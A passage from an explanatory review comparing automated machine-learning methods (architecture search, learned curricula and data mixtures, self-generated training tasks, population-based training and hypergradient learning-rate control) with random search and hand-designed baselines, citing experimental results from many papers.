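$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\;o(x)$$

The mixture changes smoothly with the numbers α, so gradient descent can adjust them to lower the validation loss while it adjusts the network's weights to lower the training loss. This is the same two-level objective as in meta-training, with the architecture in place of the optimizer. At the end, DARTS keeps only the strongest operation on each connection, so it returns a network that it has never run. If a mixture gave three operations 50, 30 and 20 percent, the final network uses only the first, even though the other two supplied half the mixture.

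### Random search as a control

Lindauer and Hutter (2019) distinguish two random baselines in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. Random sampling returns one network drawn from the search space, so on average it does as well as the average network. Random search draws many networks, scores them and returns the best. According to *Neural Architecture Search*, the best of k random networks should fall in the top 100/k percent of the space, so 100 trials should give a network in the top 1 percent.

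Early papers compared their methods with a weak version of random search. The ENAS paper tested one random network, and the DARTS paper tested 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and added early stopping. They trained each candidate for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 passes. They evaluated more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

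On Penn Treebank, this random search reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, its best training run had an error rate of 2.85 percent, against 2.89 for ENAS. The CIFAR-10 figures overstate how well random search did, because its network averaged 3.03 percent over ten runs and the ENAS figure is a single result. On Penn Treebank, random search compares better with ENAS than the published figures suggest. The DARTS paper reported a worse perplexity of 58.6 after retraining the ENAS network, and Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the published figure either.

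They then combined random search with weight sharing, which removes ENAS's controller but keeps its fast method of scoring architectures. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10. Every entry except Zoph and Le's used cutout, a training trick that blanks out part of each image.

| Search | Search method | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 11,000–22,000 | 3.65% |
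| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 for one search | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search | Early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search | Shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

DARTS did better than both random searches on CIFAR-10. On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS 55.7 (lower is better), but a repeat of the random search gave 56.5, so the order could easily be chance. Cutout, a technique devised by people, lowered the error of the same NASNet-A design from 3.41 to 2.65 percent. That 0.76-point improvement is larger than the 0.48-point range across the last six rows of the table.

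Other comparisons also favour the search methods by small margins or not at all. Reinforcement learning beat random search by just over one percentage point in the NASNet space, though this was measured after only 20 passes through the data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists an evolutionary search at 79.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and a random search in the same space at 79.0, each using 300 GPU-days. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) estimated that, on one search space, a search guided by shared weights has only a 61 percent chance of beating random search in the same time. In *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), random search did about as well as DARTS on satellite and aerial images.

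The searches that clearly won trained each candidate separately and used hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Weight sharing removes most of that compute but makes the candidates' scores less reliable, so the search method has less information to learn from. Li and Talwalkar object that the big studies gave random search no early stopping, so the reported margins over random search probably overstate the advantage at equal compute.

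### The search space and the training recipe

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with the weaker baseline, random sampling, on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random networks from the same space, and trained all the networks with the same recipe. The searched networks were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain for any method was 0.69 points.

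They then held the search space fixed and varied the training recipe. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than three percentage points between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate. With the most elaborate one, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15 percent, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. Some papers had therefore credited their search method with gains that came mostly from better training.

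Architecture search has little room to improve on random sampling in the DARTS space. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from it, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent, with an average of 97.03. The best network made almost a fifth fewer errors than the average, but some of that gap is luck, because retraining the same design with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. When Yang and colleagues replaced the menu of operations with a deliberately poor one, the average fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people choose, had a much larger effect than the operations inside them.

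The choice of search space helps explain why random search does so well. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that the random searches drew from spaces that researchers already knew to contain good networks. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) applied random search to several spaces and found that changing the space alone changed performance. Experts had already made many of the design decisions by choosing a stack of convolutional cells with shortcuts between them, a pattern taken from successful hand-designed networks.

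*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) claims that architecture search "by and large does not work". That is too strong, since Real and colleagues repeatedly beat random search, but the paper's complaint about missing baselines was fair. Li and Talwalkar checked twelve papers published at leading conferences since 2018, and none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

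### NAS-Bench-101

Researchers can measure how much a search method contributes by testing it on a table of precomputed results. NAS-Bench-101, which Google researchers and others released in 2019, lists the results of training all 423,624 networks in one small search space on CIFAR-10, three times each. Each network repeats a cell of up to five operations, each of which is one of two convolutions or a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small patch. A researcher can replay a search against the table in seconds and compare the network it finds with the best one in the space.

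*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used the NASBench-101 benchmark to compare search methods with an "oracle" that has the validation accuracy of every network and picks the highest. The oracle's choices averaged 94.18 percent accuracy on the test images. The network with the best test accuracy scored 94.32 percent, but no method using only validation results could reliably identify it.

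| Method | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 networks | 93.66% | 0.25 |
| Evolution, 2,000 networks | 93.97% | 0.26 |
| Oracle | 94.18% | 0.07 |

Evolution closed about 60 percent of the gap between random search and the oracle. Wen and Liu's team did better by training 172 random networks, fitting a model that estimates accuracy from a network's design, and then training only the designs with the highest estimates. After training about 1,000 networks in total, they roughly matched the oracle. So a good search method can reliably beat random search, at least in a space where every network is trained with the same recipe.

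The gap, however, is 0.52 points, about a sixth of the spread between training recipes that Yang and colleagues measured in a different search space. People designed the search space, chose the training recipe and decided how many cells to stack, and the search program contributed part of the 0.52 points. In terms of Gwern's argument, these experiments show a system gaining a little from controlling one choice that people had prepared well. The search spaces were too narrow to show how much it would gain from controlling the choices that people made themselves.

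### Phones and EfficientNet

Search has done best in designing networks for phones. In 2018, Google's MnasNet search measured how long each candidate took on an actual Pixel phone and put that latency into the reward:

$$\text{reward}=\text{accuracy}\times\left(\frac{\text{latency}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

The search multiplies a network's reward by 0.95 when the network takes twice the target time, so it has to be about 5 percent more accurate, in relative terms, to score the same as one that meets the target. The search produced a network with 75.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet that took 78 milliseconds per image. It was 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, the leading hand-designed network for phones, and slightly more accurate.

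*Neural Predictor* also compared this kind of search with random sampling. It trained 256 random networks that ran in 75 to 85 milliseconds on a Pixel phone, from a space of about 7 × 10¹⁷ designs. Its own search and an earlier gradient-based one both did clearly better. Search probably helps here for two reasons. An engineer cannot easily calculate how long an operation takes on a particular chip, but a program can measure it. The saving also recurs with every image the phone processes, so the search does not need a long series of training runs to be worthwhile. Google's MobileNetV3 (2019) combined search with redesign by hand, and MobileNetV4 (2024) still used search.

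EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, became the best-known searched network. A MnasNet-style search produced a small model, which was then enlarged using a formula written by people. Each step of the formula multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. The largest version matched the ImageNet accuracy of an enlarged AmoebaNet, about 84.3 percent, with 66 million weights instead of 557 million.

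It is hard to divide the credit between the search and Tan and Le's scaling formula, because the formula also improved hand-designed networks, though by less. In 2021, Irwan Bello and colleagues applied modern training methods and a new scaling rule to ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015. Their ResNets matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. EfficientNet had been chosen for its low number of arithmetic operations, but fewer operations don't always make a network faster on a given chip. EfficientNet is still used for practical image tasks, while much research on large image models has moved to hand-designed vision transformers.

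### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Researchers designed the Transformer, the basis of almost all language models, by hand in 2017. David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to improve it, starting from the Transformer instead of from random designs. Their Evolved Transformer of 2019 matched a large Transformer's translation quality with 37.6 percent fewer weights. Google used it in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, but Meena's successor, LaMDA, used an ordinary Transformer.

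Primer, So's second search, appeared in 2021 and worked with smaller pieces, the basic operations of a machine-learning library. So and colleagues traced most of its gains to squaring the output of the ReLU activation function and adding a small convolution inside self-attention. They reported that Primer needed about a quarter of the training compute of an older Transformer at 500 million weights, and about a third at 1.9 billion. As with Lion, researchers kept a simple part of a complicated search result. Some later language models adopted the squared ReLU, while the convolution spread much less.

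### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent searches mostly reduce the work of deciding where to put blocks that people have already designed. Self-attention needs a lot of computation on long texts, so developers mix it with layers that need less, and a program can choose which kind goes where. STAR (2024) and Composer (2025) search over such hybrids of attention, convolution and recurrence. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron (2025) starts from a trained language model, freezes some of its weights and searches for replacements for its attention layers that need less computation. *DASH* (2026) applies gradient-based search to the same problem and reports that the search takes minutes on one GPU. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) extends architecture search to models that send each token through only some of their parts.

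*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search often matches or beats structured search on a fixed budget, because usually only a few of the settings matter.

In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) search for language models built from operations such as matrix multiplication, addition and softmax instead of ready-made blocks. They argue that narrow search spaces probably explain why no search discovered self-attention before people did, since a program that rearranges convolutions could never produce it. Rules exclude designs whose parts do not fit together and designs that would let the network see the token it has to predict. An evolutionary search then tries 1,000 candidates, each with about a quarter of the usual training.

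| Perplexity | GPT-2 design | Mamba | Searched from scratch | Searched from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays, by character | 6.14 | 5.89 | 6.11 | 5.66 |
| Simple children's stories | 9.00 | 9.95 | 18.36 | 9.12 |

On the small Shakespeare dataset, the search from scratch matched the GPT-2 design, and the search that began with GPT-2 improved on both GPT-2 and Mamba, a hand-designed alternative to the Transformer. On the harder stories dataset, the search from scratch ended with about twice the baseline's perplexity, and starting from GPT-2 gave no improvement. Woehrle and colleagues attribute this to the bigger models and longer training that the task needs, and suspect that a better search method would help. With 1,000 trials at this scale, the wide space has more to discover than the DARTS space, but good networks are much harder to find in it.

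Every network that the search found uses some variant of attention to pass information between tokens. This is weaker evidence of rediscovery than it seems, because the rules allowed only attention and convolution for that purpose. The search also exposed bugs in early versions of the rules that gave certain combinations of operations access to the answer. Woehrle and colleagues noticed the bugs because evolution kept finding those combinations, which lowered training loss.

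## Experiments with learned curricula and data selection

Optimizer search and architecture search don't change the training data, but a system can also choose what it learns from. It can pick examples, mix data sources, set the difficulty of its tasks or write new tasks. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that algorithms that learn to act can also pick the most useful data points and decide how to acquire new data.

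His example of a program that finds a threshold with ten labels instead of 1,000 comes from active learning, in which a program asks people to label the examples that would teach it the most. This saves expensive human labeling. Pretraining on text needs no such labels, so data selection there mainly saves computation, but choosing the data also uses computation.

Selected data can help because it is better in general, in which case a team can select it once and train every later model on it. It can also help because it suits what the model has learned so far, in which case the selection has to continue during training. The case for self-directed training depends on the second kind of gain, because an offline search can achieve the first.

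### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning starts a network on easy examples and adds harder ones later. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested the idea by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. It scored each image by how reliably networks that had not trained on it labeled it correctly. Training started with a fraction of the images and added the rest on a schedule, from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random order was a control, because the training set grew in the same way but the images were not sorted by difficulty.

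Random order did as well as easiest-first and hardest-first order on standard image datasets. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but Wu and her co-authors had tried 180 schedules for each order, and the best of that many is likely to look good by chance. For a fair comparison, they also trained 540 ordinary networks, split them into 180 groups of three and took the group with the best average. No curriculum was significantly better than that group.

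Easy-first order gave no advantage in training runs of 17,600 steps, but it helped in runs of 1,760 steps and helped more in runs of 352. It also had a large advantage when the researchers scrambled 20 to 80 percent of the labels. At 20 and 60 percent, though, the best schedules never showed the network the mislabeled images, so the gain came from better data rather than from the order.

Language-model pretraining resembles both conditions, since models see most text only once and web text is full of errors. But Wu and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They also scored the difficulty of examples before training began, so their curricula could not adapt to what a network had learned.

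### Picking tasks by learning progress

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, built a controller that does react. It is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, sees only the payoff of that option, and shifts toward the options that pay best. Here the options are N training tasks, and the probability of picking task k is

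$$\pi(k) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}} + \frac{\epsilon}{N}$$

Each task has a weight w, and a parameter ε, set to 0.05, gives every task some chance of being chosen. With three tasks at weights 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities of choosing them are 56, 22 and 22 percent. The network trains on a batch from the chosen task, and the program measures how much the network learned per unit of processing time. If the progress is large compared with earlier batches, the task's weight goes up. The bandit algorithm also moves a little of each task's weight to the other tasks, because the most useful task changes as the network learns.

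Measuring progress is the hard part. The simplest measure, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on a batch after the network has trained on that same batch. For a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, its average value is

$$\text{prediction gain} = \text{true progress} + \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla L)$$

The second term is the variance of the gradient, so noisy tasks seem more instructive than they are. A network can lower its loss on a batch of random symbols by memorizing some of them, but this does not help it predict the next batch. Measuring the loss on a fresh batch from the same task removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier.

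In one experiment, the network had to copy a sequence of random bits a given number of times. Sequence lengths and repeat counts each ran from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks, and the goal was to solve the hardest one. Training on that task alone failed. The best controller solved it about twice as fast as uniform sampling, which picks all tasks equally often. It chose tasks using an estimate of how much information each batch added to the weights, which requires training that keeps a probability distribution over every weight. With ordinary training, controllers that used prediction gain or two related measures were only somewhat faster than uniform sampling, and those that used three other measures were much slower.

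On 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain clearly beat uniform sampling, while most of the other measures matched it or did worse. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark" and suspect that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest already dominate its gradients, which would give it a kind of curriculum even under uniform sampling. These results also weaken Gwern's claim that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, because a controller with a misleading measure of progress has no reliable signal for when to go back to uniform sampling.

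### The compute that selection uses

The bandit needs little extra computation to get its feedback, because it measures progress on data that the network trains on anyway. Other methods score more examples than they train on. Training on an example takes a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as much computation. A method that scores four candidates for every one it keeps does about seven units of computation where ordinary training does three. Each chosen example then has to improve the model as much as 2.3 random ones to make up for the extra computation.

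Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested two such methods on a 120-million-weight version of BERT, an older language model. Selective backprop trains mostly on the examples with the highest loss. RHO loss prefers examples on which the model's loss is much higher than a reference model's, so it skips both text the model already knows and text that nobody could predict.

Earlier papers often counted training steps instead of time, or compared a finished run with a baseline whose learning rate was still high. Kaddour's team gave every method the same number of hours on the same reference GPU and decayed the learning rate to fit that time. The table shows scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where higher is better.

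| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, neither method differed from random batches by as much as a point, and neither beat them on validation loss in any of three text collections. Selection time explains only part of this, because random batches still matched both methods on the language tests when Kaddour and colleagues did not count the extra computation. The runs lasted a day at most on one GPU, so the results do not rule out gains in much longer training.

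### Learned mixtures of data sources

Excess loss has worked better for weighting whole data sources. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used it to set the proportions of the 22 sources in the Pile, a public text collection whose original proportions people had chosen by rules of thumb.

They first trained a reference model of 280 million weights on the default mixture. Then they trained a second model of the same size, called the proxy, and adjusted the weight α of each source i at every step:

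$$\alpha_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{\lambda_j}}$$

λ is the proxy's excess loss on the source, compared with the reference model. Suppose web pages and mathematics problems both start at 50 percent, and the proxy has an excess loss of 0.2 on web pages and none on mathematics. The new weights are 55 and 45 percent. At the end, Xie's team averaged the weights over all steps and trained an 8-billion-weight model on the resulting mixture.

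The new mixture raised the share of general web pages from 11 to 61 percent and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. The large model ended 6.5 points more accurate on question-answering and similar tests, and it matched the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Including the two small models, which used 8 percent as much compute as the large run, reaching that accuracy took a little under half the usual compute. The large model also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen.

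The default mixture was easy to beat, however. Xie and colleagues also tried a Google dataset with eight sources, for which engineers had tuned the mixture by its results on test tasks. DoReMi's first mixture did about as well as equal proportions, and its second, which started from the first, did about as well as the engineers' mixture. This is a good result because DoReMi never saw the test tasks, and tuning by hand can mean training a great many models. But the method only reduced the computation needed for the search, and the final model was no better. DoReMi can also choose quite different mixtures depending on the proxy model. A one-billion-weight proxy favored a different collection of web text than the smaller proxy did, and the large model trained on its mixture was worse, though still better than with the default mixture.

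DoReMi also allows a rough test of whether changing the weights during training matters. The proxy model trained with weights that changed at every step, while a new model of the same size trained with the average of those weights. The table gives each model's loss averaged over the 22 sources.

| Training mixture | 280 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.32 | 1.87 |
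| Weights that change during the run (the proxy) | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Average of those weights, fixed | 2.13 | 1.83 |

The fixed average did best at both sizes, and at one billion weights the changing mixture did worse than the default. The test is confounded because the proxy trained on equal amounts of every source and multiplied each loss by its weight, whereas the new model trained on more text from the heavily weighted sources. Xie and colleagues suspect this difference explains the gap. Still, the fixed mixture was enough to get DoReMi's gain without changing the mixture during the main run.

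### A rating for every text

Sources are a coarse unit, since a good website and a broken one can both fall under "web pages". Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a network to score individual texts. Their Google DeepMind team included most of the developers of DiscoRL, and it used the same tool, the meta-gradient. The rater gives each text x a score φ(x), which sets the weight w of that text in the batch's gradient g:

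$$g = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell(x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}$$

Two texts with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The outer loop then asks how a different weight would have changed the loss L on held-out text after the update. For a single step of plain gradient descent, which moves the model from θ to θ′, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\;\nabla L(\theta')\cdot\nabla \ell(x_i)$$

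A text gets a higher score if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the held-out text, because learning from it then also helps the model predict other text. The gradient of a garbled text points in a largely unrelated direction, so the text gets a low score. Calian's team used Adam instead of plain gradient descent and computed the meta-gradient through two updates. Using four or eight updates made little difference, although even eight is a very short unroll.

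The team meta-trained a separate rater for each dataset, using language models of 400 million weights, and then used the scores only to discard text. Dropping 75 percent worked best for the Pile. Even counting the compute used to run the rater, a one-billion-weight model trained on the remaining text needed up to 46.6 percent less compute to match training on the unfiltered data. The rater has only 50 million weights, so scoring four texts to keep one adds about 7 percent to the compute, and this share falls as the trained model grows.

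Meta-training a rater took 58.4 percent of the compute of one such run. By the break-even rule, at the best reported saving, the rater recovers that compute after 0.584/0.466 runs, or about 1.25. VeLO and Lion did far worse on language models. The raters also worked for models with 50 million to one billion weights.

The gain depends on how dirty the data is. C4 is a web collection already cleaned with simple rules, such as deleting duplicates and lines that do not end in punctuation. On C4, discarding only 10 percent of the data worked best, and the gains were small, with some test results getting worse. In the Pile, the low-rated texts included broken character encodings, scanning errors, long stretches of blank space and tables of numbers. Handwritten filters could catch many of these, so part of the 46.6 percent gain probably comes from having any filter at all. The C4 result is therefore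 a better guide to how much a learned rater adds to simple filtering.

A rater also gives a text the same score at every stage of the model's training. A team can therefore filter a dataset once and reuse it, as with any offline search. Calian and colleagues mention adapting the ratings during training as a possible extension.

### Setting difficulty by regret

Timing should matter more in reinforcement learning, where an agent that never reaches its goal earns no reward and has little to learn from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which automatically adjusts the difficulty of the training environments.

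PAIRED trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The adversary builds the environment, for example by placing the walls and the goal of a maze. If its only aim were to make the protagonist fail, it would wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore added an antagonist, a second agent that attempts the same maze. The adversary earns the regret, which is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward:

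$$\text{regret} = \max_{\text{attempts}} U_{\text{antagonist}} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{attempts}}\, U_{\text{protagonist}}$$

The adversary's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist earns 0.8 and the protagonist 0.3, the adversary earns 0.5. It earns zero for an impossible maze, where both agents earn zero, and almost nothing for a trivial maze, which both agents solve. Agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so the largest regret tends to come from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

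The researchers tested the agents on human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen. The table shows the share of successful attempts on the two hardest mazes.

| Training environments | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built only to make the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Agents trained on random environments also did well on easier layouts. PAIRED's advantage on the hard layouts is large, but its mazes differ from the random ones in content as well as order, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order. PAIRED also trains three networks to get one useful agent.

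*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) suggests that selecting levels may matter more than designing them. It proposes several fixes to PAIRED, including a bonus for varied behavior, and reports that they made it comparable to two other methods, PLR and ACCEL. PLR generates levels at random, without a trained designer, and returns to those on which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. ACCEL does the same and also makes small changes to these levels. Both methods choose levels while the agent learns, so they support adaptive difficulty, but a simple rule is enough to provide it.

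### Tasks and training data written by the model

In PAIRED, people define the kind of environment and the adversary fills in the details. A language model can instead write whole tasks. *Absolute Zero* (2025) does this with short programs, which a computer can run to find the right answer. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and then sorts the list turns the input 3, 1 into 2, 6. The model can be asked to predict the output from the program and the input, to find an input that produces the output, or to write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description.

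The same model proposes the tasks and learns to solve them. Before a task joins the training pool, the system runs the program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time, since otherwise the stored answer could be wrong. The pool also supplies examples for the next proposals. A task can pass these checks and still be trivial. As with PAIRED's mazes, the model learns most from tasks it can solve only some of the time.

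The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to the reinforcement learning stage, because the method starts from a pretrained language model. It also relies on tasks whose answers a program can check, and many writing and judgment tasks have no such answers.

In SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model writes the data that will change its own weights. This is a form of self-edit, which *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines as an executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to do better on a task. A self-edit could in principle be any program, but in both studies it consists only of training data and hyperparameters, which a fixed update method uses to change the weights.

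In one of SEAL's experiments, a model with one billion weights worked on ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, and the researchers applied each self-edit to a separate copy of the model. They then reinforced only the self-edits whose copy solved the puzzle. One pass through the training puzzles therefore produced 165 updated models.

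After reinforcement, 72.5 percent of SEAL's self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer on a test of eight new puzzles with five self-edits each. Before reinforcement, 20 percent did (8 of 40), and without any update to its weights the model solved none of the puzzles. The model learned to choose better data and settings for itself, but the test was tiny and included only puzzles that the model could solve after training with the best known configuration. An "oracle" version of this training still did better than SEAL, so the model's choices did not match the best available recipe.

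## Automated hyperparameter control against hand-derived scaling rules

SEAL's developers could compare 165 updated models because each update took little computation. A company that trains a frontier language model can usually afford only one full-size run. Trying 64 combinations of settings on a run the size of DeepSeek's would take about 178 million GPU-hours, so engineers tune on much smaller models. Search programs reduce the compute this tuning takes, and hand-derived formulas predict how the best settings change with size. A controller that corrected the settings during the large run would make both unnecessary, but it would have to work the first time.

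### Random search, Bayesian search and early stopping

With 64 trials and two settings, a grid search tests only eight values of each setting. Random search draws both settings anew for every trial, so it tests 64 values of each with the same compute. This helps a lot if the loss depends mostly on one setting, such as the learning rate.

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the loss for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries settings whose predicted loss is low or very uncertain. Because each choice depends on earlier results, the trials have to run largely in sequence, which takes too long when one trial lasts weeks.

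*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) sped up random search by stopping weak trials early. Suppose a program trains 64 random settings for one unit each, then the best 16 for four units, the best four for 16 units, and the winner for 64. Each round takes 64 units, so the search takes 256 in all, compared with 4,096 for training all 64 settings fully. A setting that starts slowly may be dropped too soon, so Hyperband repeats the procedure with fewer settings and longer first rounds. The team reported speed-ups of more than ten times over popular Bayesian methods on a variety of problems.

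In language-model pretraining, however, early results predict final results poorly. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in a run, when the learning rate decays, so they compare optimizers only at the end. A high learning rate can keep the loss noisy until the decay begins, and a search that drops weak runs early may discard the setting that would have finished best.

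The AlgoPerf competition gives a rough estimate of how much tuning speeds up training. According to Kasimbeg and colleagues, the winner of the external-tuning contest trained about 24 percent faster than the self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, on the seven tasks that both completed. The external-tuning winner could try different settings on five machines, but part of its lead came from a better optimizer. The entry that tuned within its run, trying three settings in sequence, finished far behind the untuned baseline.

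### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced PBT, which replaces separate trials with a population of networks that train simultaneously and copy one another.

1. Each network starts with its own random weights and settings and trains for a while, for example a million steps.
2. The program scores each network on the real goal, such as game reward or translation quality, which can differ from the training loss.
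3. Each of the four worst networks discards its weights and settings and takes over those of a randomly chosen network among the four best.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, so a learning rate of 0.0010 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008.
5. All 20 networks continue training, and the cycle repeats until the end.

The best network's hyperparameter settings over the course of training form a schedule that nobody planned. The procedure takes no longer than a single training run, but it uses 20 times as many machines.

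| Task | Networks | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels (percent of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games (percent of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games (percent of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU, a quality score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

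Higher is better in every row. In the games, random search used the same number of agents as PBT, so PBT's advantage did not come from more compute. In translation, the baseline's settings came from extensive hand tuning and Bayesian optimization. PBT found a learning-rate schedule much like the baseline's, with a sharp early rise and then a gradual decay. PBT gained 0.52 points on the validation set, which it was optimizing, but only 0.35 on the test set.

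Changing settings during the run helped in reinforcement learning. On DeepMind Lab, full PBT beat agents trained throughout with PBT's final settings. In one maze where agents had to remember the goal's location, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience they learned from at each update. An agent's data changes as it improves, so its best settings can plausibly change too. This reason doesn't apply to pretraining, where the text doesn't depend on what the model does.

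In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues turned PBT into a service that starts short trials from saved weights and needs no access to their training code. They used it to train WaveNet, a model that generates speech. But PBT takes too much compute for a frontier run. Jaderberg and colleagues got erratic and often worse results with populations of ten or fewer, and found that 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent gains. Twenty copies of DeepSeek's run would take about 56 million GPU-hours.

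### Greedy control of the learning rate

PBT copies whichever network currently performs best, so it can discard settings that would do better later. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used PBT with 50 networks to control the learning rate of a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet. Cutting the learning rate improves performance immediately, so PBT cut it early. Its schedule reached 71.7 percent test accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule.

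Their fix, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups, one of which behaves greedily. Other networks score highly if they improve quickly when they continue training with the greedy group's settings, which rewards potential for later training over current performance. FIRE PBT reached 76.5 percent, only matching a schedule that engineers already had, despite using a population of networks and an elaborate controller. It assumes that, of two similar networks, the one improving faster will end up better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) criticizes this as a strong assumption and instead runs groups that copy and change settings at different intervals, so that some settings get a longer trial.

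Another kind of controller needs only one network. Hypergradient descent applies gradient descent to the learning rate itself. With g for the gradient at each step and γ for a small constant, the rule for plain gradient descent is

$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + \gamma\; g_t\cdot g_{t-1}$$

The dot product is positive if two successive gradients point in similar directions, which suggests that the last step was too short. In the one-weight model from the start, the first gradient is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 makes the second gradient −9.6, so the product is 153.6, and with γ = 0.0001 the learning rate rises to 0.065. A learning rate of 0.3 overshoots and makes the second gradient 22.4, so the product is −358.4 and the learning rate falls to 0.264. Both changes move the learning rate toward its best value, 0.125.

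*Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) gave hypergradient descent its name, although Almeida and others had proposed the idea in 1998. The method needs little computation and only enough extra memory to store the previous gradient (*Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent*, 2026). *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) describes recent proofs that it converges. But the method adds a new setting to choose, γ, and it takes only the previous step into account, so it is greedy too.

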